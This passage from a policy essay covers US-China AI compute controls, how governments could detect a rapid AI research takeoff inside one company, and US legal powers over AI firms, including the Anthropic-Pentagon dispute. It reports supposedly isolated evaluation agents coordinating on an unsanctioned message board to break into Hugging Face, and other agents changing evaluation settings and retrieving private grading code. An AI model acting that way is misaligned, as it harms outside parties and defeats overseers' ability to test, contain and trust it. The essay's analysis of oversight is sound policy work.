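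Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia should be making nearly a hundred million a year by 2028.

### Compute by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records, which work fairly well because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

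ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent. It puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world's compute. The difference between a tenth and an eighth is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. The gap between the largest single sites is wider. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

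### What the gap is worth in months

We can express a gap in compute as the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If the leader has R times as much compute and the follower's compute multiplies by g each year, the follower needs 12 × ln R / ln g months. Based on compute shares of 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, R is about 7.2.

The growth rate depends on whether one counts chip sales or installed compute. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. All installed AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Both are global rates, and China's may be lower, which would make the delays longer.

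The table also includes two scenarios from the think tank IFP for compute acquired in 2026. In one, the United States bans all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggles any. In the other, the United States approves sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's B300.

| Comparison | Ratio | Months at 2.5× a year | Months at 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American to Chinese compute since 2022 | 7.2 | 26 | 20 |
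| New compute in 2026, total ban and no smuggling | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| New compute in 2026, B30A sales allowed | just under 4 | 18 | 14 |
| China's compute in 2025, with and without smuggled chips | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |

On these figures, a perfect ban would give the United States 21 to 27 more months of compute growth than selling B30As would. Smuggling through 2025 took away only four or five months. The last row is based on smuggled chips making up a third of China's compute. If they made up half, which Epoch AI considers possible, smuggling would have taken away seven to nine months.

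Chinese models are about four to seven months behind American ones, while China's compute is 20 to 26 months behind. The models lag less because ideas and model outputs cross borders more easily than chips, and because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. If capability lags stay in the same proportion to compute lags, the perfect ban would lengthen the American capability lead by about four to seven months compared with selling B30As, and smuggling has shortened it by about one month. The proportion may well change, but this is a better first guess than treating a month of compute as a month of capability.

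### Whether the controls preserve the lead

The Council on Foreign Relations think tank argues that the chip controls are holding. It calculated that Huawei would make only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even on aggressive assumptions about its production. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. On this view, China can get close only if the United States sells it the chips.

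Chinese developers have also said that they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then leading Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to next-generation research while his team used most of its compute just to meet customers' demand. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute.

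These developers have reasons to blame chips, since doing so excuses a weaker model and may help persuade Washington to let them buy more. But what Chinese companies do supports what they say. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. An earlier Epoch AI report noted that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have all placed large orders for the weakened Nvidia chips sold legally in China. Buyers of smuggled chips sometimes pay up to twice the manufacturer's price, which they would not do if they had good alternatives.

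Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite the chip controls. Their developers have used scarce compute efficiently and benefited indirectly from American compute through distillation. The short lag doesn't show that the controls do nothing, because without them it might be even shorter, or China might be ahead.

Critics also argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute after the United States restricted the H20, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which helps Huawei fix them. Nvidia improved its software the same way, by working closely with demanding customers.

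The best reply to the critics is that China was paying for a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, and that it restricted H20 imports when it could have bought them freely. Selling China more chips might therefore not slow Huawei much. The controls on memory and equipment also hold Huawei back directly. The critics' case is stronger over longer periods. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, and Huawei plans to start stacking processor circuits vertically in 2030. If the takeoff comes in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped create the Chinese competition they were meant to prevent.

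### Many AI researchers, and not much time

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, makes recursive self-improvement central to the debate over American technology controls. If AI systems did most AI research, compute would matter more than it does now, because a company with more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments. A Chinese company that obtained the same model might still run far fewer copies of it.

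In the growth model introduced earlier, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is one half, both countries start from the same capability, and a takeoff takes six months in the United States, then China would need about 16 months with 7.2 times less compute. At IFP's ratios for new compute, it would need about 12 months if the United States sold B30As, and 33 months under a perfect ban. If extra researchers mostly duplicated each other's work and λ were only 0.3, China would need 11 months at the ratio of 7.2. How much the controls matter in a takeoff therefore depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured for AI researchers.

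National totals could also mislead, because chips in one American company's data centres do not help a rival's research. If the leading American company had a fifth of American compute and China put all of its compute into one project, the ratio between them would be 1.4, not the national 7.2.

Controls can also come too late. If a six-month takeoff began tomorrow, a new restriction would not remove any chips already in China. Even if the United States stopped China from gaining any new compute while its own kept growing 3.3 times a year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would start at 7.2 and reach about 13 only when the takeoff ended. With λ at one half, China's research would slow only modestly relative to America's, from 2.7 times slower at the start to 3.6 times slower at the end.

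This is a good argument against relying on new controls in an emergency, but a much weaker one against the existing controls, which have shaped China's stock of chips since 2022. Installed compute doubles about every seven months, so roughly half of the world's AI compute at any time is less than seven months old. A restriction imposed a year before a takeoff could therefore affect most of the chips China would have when the takeoff began. Once a takeoff was under way, ending Chinese companies' access to rented chips would work faster than any export ban, because a data centre could do it the same day.

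## Whether a government would notice a takeoff inside one company

A data centre operator can cut off a tenant in a day, but first somebody in authority has to know that a takeoff has begun. The government may not know if the takeoff begins inside one company, with models that nobody outside it has used.

In 2014 Bostrom expected states to start looking once prominent scientists believed that superintelligence might be close. Intelligence agencies would then probably monitor the relevant groups and people. Following only the leading project would be fairly easy, because agencies could concentrate on the few best-funded ones and because capable researchers leave a trail of papers, talks and degrees.

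He also gave reasons why states might miss it. A project could hide behind an ordinary software company, and only skilled people reading its code would find out. Some breakthroughs arrive without a series of smaller advances beforehand. Officials might be slow to understand, or industry might lobby to protect a profitable business. Leaders might also not act on a correct warning. Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in August 1939, but Roosevelt approved a greatly expanded research effort only in October 1941.

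Frontier AI now needs enormous data centres, whereas Bostrom assumed that AI research needed little more than a personal computer. The companies that own these data centres also advertise their models, so no agency has to search for the leading projects. An agency would find it harder to learn how good a company's newest model is and how much of the company's research that model does.

### From a signal to a decision

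Before a government can respond, a signal has to reach officials, someone has to interpret it, and someone with authority has to decide what to do. The first Soviet atomic test shows how long this can take even with a very clear signal. The bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, and five days later an American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. President Truman announced the test 20 days after that, and took another 130 days to order work on the hydrogen bomb. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, some senior doubters did not want to believe the American nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more intelligence. The article says AI probably won't offer an equivalent of those filters.

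The table combines those intervals with some from 2026. The quick decision time is a guess.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 week, if the company comes forward | 3 months, if officials wait for a quarterly report |
| Interpretation | 3 weeks, as in 1949 | 11 weeks, as METR took at Anthropic in 2026 |
| Decision | 2 weeks, if the government is already alarmed | 4 months, as in 1949 and 1950 |
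| Total | 6 weeks | about 10 months |

A one-month takeoff would end before even a quick government had decided how to respond. In a six-month takeoff, a quick government would have four and a half months left after deciding, while a slow one would decide four months after the takeoff ended. In a 24-month takeoff, either government would have more than a year left.

Early notice matters more than these totals suggest. If capability doubled every month for six months, it would be 64 times higher at the end but only about 2.8 times higher after six weeks, so a government that acted by then would do so before nearly all of the growth.

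### Models that stay inside the company

Most safety testing takes place before a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash-testing, which makes sense for cars because the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model can speed up research or be stolen even if it is never released.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own systems internally. It argues that companies will use their most advanced systems before anyone else does. A company could have those systems do AI research, use the results to build better systems, and gather a great deal of power without outsiders detecting it. The paper recommends that companies tell selected parts of government about their internal use.

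The closest thing to a federal arrangement for noticing a takeoff inside a company is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days and to set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.

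Some summaries, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) and one by the law firm King & Spalding, say that the 30 days come before public release. The order's text would usually give officials earlier notice, since trusted partners tend to get a model before the public does.

The order can reach a model that a company keeps for internal use, but only if the company wants it to. Developers may ask the government to determine whether models "under development" qualify. But the access period is counted back from a planned release, so there is no date to count from if the company plans no release. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

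The NSA's test is also limited by its focus on hacking. A model that is very good at AI research will probably be good at hacking too, since both depend on programming, so the test might detect it by accident. But officials could not tell from the score how much research the model was doing or how soon the next one would arrive.

The order's history supports Bostrom's worry about lobbying. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days' access, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The cut in access was a bigger loss than the delay, which lasted only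 twelve days.

Companies still have some reason to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those who stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. But the federal government had a stronger tool until January 2025, when Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. That order relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they intended to release the model.

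### Reports to boards, states and Brussels

Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers models in training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend), and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should check the monitoring too, and a committee of the board should receive all the reports.

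The reports go to the company's own directors. The accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its main value for detection may be the records it produces, because an official who already suspected a takeoff would at least know which documents to ask for.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

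The law defines catastrophic risk by its possible results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Rapid research alone does not qualify. If a company's models had made its research ten times faster but the company considered them safe, it could truthfully report that the risk was low. Its summary would go to the emergency office in Sacramento, which may have nobody who can understand its implications.

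New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Congress could still weaken both laws. The law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

The European Union has more formal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ training operations. This can happen before training ends, so the Commission may learn of a large model well before the provider's customers do.

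But these duties concern models for the European market. The act's preamble excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI that designs next year's product is "essential" to providing it, and a six-month takeoff might well finish before they settled the question.

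### Staff, rivals and electricity

Employees can see a takeoff without waiting for a report. California's law protects some employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who noticed only that research had sped up greatly would have no obvious violation to report.

Staff warnings can also never get past a company's executives. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report came out on 29 September, more than two months after the hacking.

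Rival companies may be more useful informants. They hire each other's staff, test each other's products and have the expertise to interpret what they find. A company that feared falling permanently behind would have a strong reason to tell Washington, but also a reason to exaggerate, so officials would need some way to check its claims.

A takeoff is easier for a government to notice if several companies in the country share it. The government can then hear from several boards, workforces and competitors, so one chief executive's decision to stay quiet matters much less.

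Data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show their buildings and cooling equipment, and utilities know how much power they use. A government can use this to make a reasonable estimate of a company's total compute, but not to tell what the compute is for. If a company raises the share of its compute used for research from 40 percent to 80 percent, its research compute doubles but its electricity use hardly changes. Customers might notice tighter usage limits, but a popular new product would also cause those.

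Chip records also have a gap. Under the November 2026 export rule, exporters must file reports when they send advanced chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia. No comparable federal rule covers chips that the same company installs in Texas, where a takeoff would be more likely.

### Mythos, the runaway agents and the broken cryptography

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale because of its hacking ability, offering it to selected organisations to secure their software. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the June executive order to this announcement. The order came within about two months and set a deadline of 1 August for designing the access framework. The company's public announcement therefore led to a voluntary framework three to four months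 later.

Interpreting Mythos' capabilities also took time. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had a reason to announce Mythos, because it wanted help securing software that others maintained. A company with a model that was unusually good at AI research would have no such reason and could use the model without announcing it.

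An incident at OpenAI is a harder test, because the company had not planned to show anyone what its agents did. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

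| When in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Months before the attack | OpenAI executives reportedly brush aside internal safety warnings |
| July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| August | METR publishes its investigation of the agents |
| 29 September | The New York Times reports the earlier warnings, and the White House accord addresses models that hack other systems |
| Mid-October | The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test models |
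| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies |

Public authorities were slow here even though there was an outside victim. In the same month, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. No other company was broken into, and in such cases outsiders depend on the developer to detect what its agents are doing and disclose it. European law may not help. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue its research exemption covers this kind of testing.

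The cryptography case went much better. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had told the US government before the public. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

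Officials thus learned of a capability inside two companies before its release, understood it, and began to act before the public knew. But a broken cipher is close to the easiest kind of warning for a government to recognize. A mathematician can check it, the NSA employs many of the people best able to do so, and the danger to the government's own networks is obvious. Faster AI research gives officials no single result to check. The companies also chose to come forward, perhaps partly because hiding such a discovery would have been indefensible if it had leaked.

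### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic publishes more numbers about automated research than most companies do. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

The striking rise over six months is hard to convert into a research speedup. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if people spend a lot of time checking the results.

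Other measures have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

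Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This match rate may be a better warning sign than lines of code, since choosing what to try next is the part of research that people have kept doing themselves the longest.

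The most thorough outside attempt to combine these signs is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

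The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. That share matters because a speed-up from buying more chips would not lead to further speed-ups in the same way.

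Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. On a more modest reading, progress is 1.3 times as fast and may stay at that speed. Both are consistent with METR's range, so an official would have to choose between them.

### Reading the signs without the company

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is sensible, since the details might also help China catch up, but officials who have only the public report cannot check its conclusion. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

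A company's public account can also differ from its private one. In August, Anthropic said in its public *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

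*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. Examples missing from the public version of the report made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

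An official with no access to the company could still watch public benchmarks. The ECI normally rises 14 points a year, and Epoch AI's forecast for a new record in November had a margin of about five points either way. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, new records would move outside that margin in about 4.3 months. At ten times the normal pace, this would take about two weeks. Both figures assume the company keeps releasing its best models, which it might stop doing in a takeoff.

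American intelligence agencies could not easily spy on the company instead, because they face legal restrictions on collecting information about American companies. Chinese agencies do not face these restrictions, so Beijing might learn of a takeoff in San Francisco before Washington did. The Chinese government has fewer such problems monitoring its own companies, and it already tells leading AI staff when they may travel.

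The remaining option is access that the company grants voluntarily or is legally compelled to give. Companies have been surprisingly cooperative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

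Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor. Gyges argues that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only the authority Anthropic gives it, which Anthropic can withdraw at any time. A bank supervisor works for the state. This is a strong objection to relying on METR as a regulator, but a weaker one to using it as a source of information, because METR has been willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

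Anthropic already does much of the monitoring an official would want. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. A government could ask for the same data every week and put two or three competent people in each frontier company to interpret it. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports, might provide the authority if a company refused.

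Officials who already knew how fast a company's research normally moved could plausibly get a signal within a week and interpret it in another three weeks. If the decision still took four months, the slow case would take about five months instead of ten, slightly less than the length of a six-month takeoff.

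## How a state could take over a company's lead

Once a government knows that a takeoff has begun inside a company, it can try to direct how the company uses its lead, or take the lead for itself. Its options range from a contract clause to seizing the business, and most measures in between leave the company in private hands. Analysts of AI policy use the term "soft nationalization" for growing government control of private AI companies without ownership. They expect the state to add one measure at a time as its security worries grow, and to consider ownership only if lesser measures fail.

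Cost is one reason to expect governments not to nationalise AI labs. Google's lab is closely tied to its search, advertising and cloud businesses, so taking it would damage a company worth trillions of dollars. Officials also tend to want specific things, such as first use of a model for defence or assurance that its weights will not reach China, and they can get those without owning the lab. But both arguments assume that officials see AI as one important industry among others. If they came to believe that a company was months from building something far more capable than people, they might accept lawsuits and a market crash to control it.

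### From contracts to ownership

The table puts the main American powers in order, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Power | What it allows | What the government has used it for | When a court might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Setting terms for the AI it buys, or buying elsewhere | "Any lawful use" clauses in Pentagon contracts, 2026 | If it uses contracts to punish a company's speech |
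| Security rules for contractors | Vetting a company's staff, buildings and networks before it handles secrets | Anthropic's Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting | If it imposes them on a company that does no secret work |
| Export controls on models | Requiring a licence before foreigners, including staff, can use a model | The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | If giving someone access to a model is not an "export" |
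| Equity stakes | Votes, information and a share of profits | A tenth of Intel, 2025 | If the company has not agreed to sell |
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first, subsidising production, demanding information | Masks and ventilators during the pandemic | If it orders a company to make something new, or to stop work |
| Seizure | Taking over property and paying for it | The railways, 1917 to 1920 | If Congress has not authorised it |

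A government can own a large stake in a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take just under 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. It got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. It could demand that share because a Japanese company needed its approval to buy US Steel. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over publishing model weights, but the government would need to offer something in return, such as faster permits for power plants.

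### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War and has since repeatedly widened what counts as "national defense" under it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, ranks the DPA first among existing laws that could help the government oversee frontier models.

Three parts of the act survive. Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers, as it did for masks and ventilators, and purports to let it allocate materials, services and facilities. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and the Pentagon used it in April 2020 to spend $133 million on masks. Title VII lets the government demand information, and Biden used it to obtain reports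 on training runs. Title VII also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects those companies from antitrust suits. Frontier companies could use such an agreement to share safety research or to limit how fast they scale up training.

In a takeoff, the government could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to get priority for its work on a cloud company's computing power. It could also try to steer scarce chips towards companies that accept its conditions. The memo describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely use of the act.

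A company ordered to hand over a model without usage limits might have grounds to refuse. Under the act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a customer that will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer that has never sold an unrestricted model could argue both. The government would reply that it wants the same model the company already sells, and that the limits exist only in the contract. The government's case looks stronger if the model could do the work without retraining.

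The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Congress renews its remaining powers for only a few years at a time (the 2019 renewal ran until September 2025), so a president who planned to use them in a takeoff would need Congress to keep them in force.

### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he lacked the authority to do so because Congress had not given it to him. The ruling came 55 days after the seizure, so a government that unlawfully seized an AI company at the start of a one-month takeoff might keep it until the takeoff was over.

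Seizure is much easier to defend when a statute authorizes it. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before. Congress then based the owners' compensation on the railways' average income over three earlier years.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably owe money for a company's methods as well as its buildings. The court also held that owners who can sue for compensation afterwards generally cannot block the taking. A government with clear authority could therefore take the model weights first and argue about the price for years. The price would be hard to settle because a company's market value during a takeoff would depend heavily on whether investors expected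 the government to seize it.

### The Anthropic dispute

The closest thing to a test of these powers is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military customers use Claude for some purposes that its ordinary terms forbade, including offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

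The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI.

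Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to declare the company essential to national security, rather than a risk to it, and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

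Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump posted on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

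Anthropic received formal notices on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different statutes. Each went to a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
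| First ruling | 26 March: injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: no stay for Anthropic |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judgment for Anthropic | 25 September: judgment for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The April ruling in Washington decided only whether to suspend the second designation while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm and promised to work quickly. They still refused to suspend the designation because they were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

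In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not first given the company a proper chance to respond. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. The official who wrote it warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government backed away from the claim. Two days after writing the memo, the same official had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here".

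Lin also found nothing in section 3252 that let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it could not make everyone else do the same.

The Washington court's decision depended largely on how section 4713 defines a supply-chain risk. The definition covers any person who might "manipulate" a system, and two of the three judges read that word as requiring no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes their view that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On that reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk because it openly enforces a contract that limits military use. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.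 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's judgement that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk.

The different statutes explain only part of the split, because the Washington court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional objections. Its decision is the latest ruling in the dispute, and the section 4713 designation remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

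### Exclusion is easier than compulsion

The government has kept Anthropic out of Pentagon procurement, but it has not obtained an unrestricted Claude. It could do without one because OpenAI was close behind and willing to sell. If one company had been far ahead of all the others, the government would have had no substitute and much more reason to use the Defense Production Act. In a national takeoff shared by several companies, each has less power to refuse because the government can turn to another.

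Anthropic's capability also limited how far the government was willing to go. In April, news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Less than two months earlier, Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA, so the courts have not ruled on it. They also have not considered a demand for weights or an order to train a model. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits by technical means, so removing the limits would have required only a new contract. But training a model to do things Claude refuses to do would take months of skilled work from people who might object to it.

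The case also shows how slowly courts move compared with a takeoff. Lin issued her injunction 27 days after the 27 February announcements, but her final judgment took 181 days and the Washington ruling 210. In a six-month takeoff, only the injunction would have come early enough to make much difference.

### An order that took one evening

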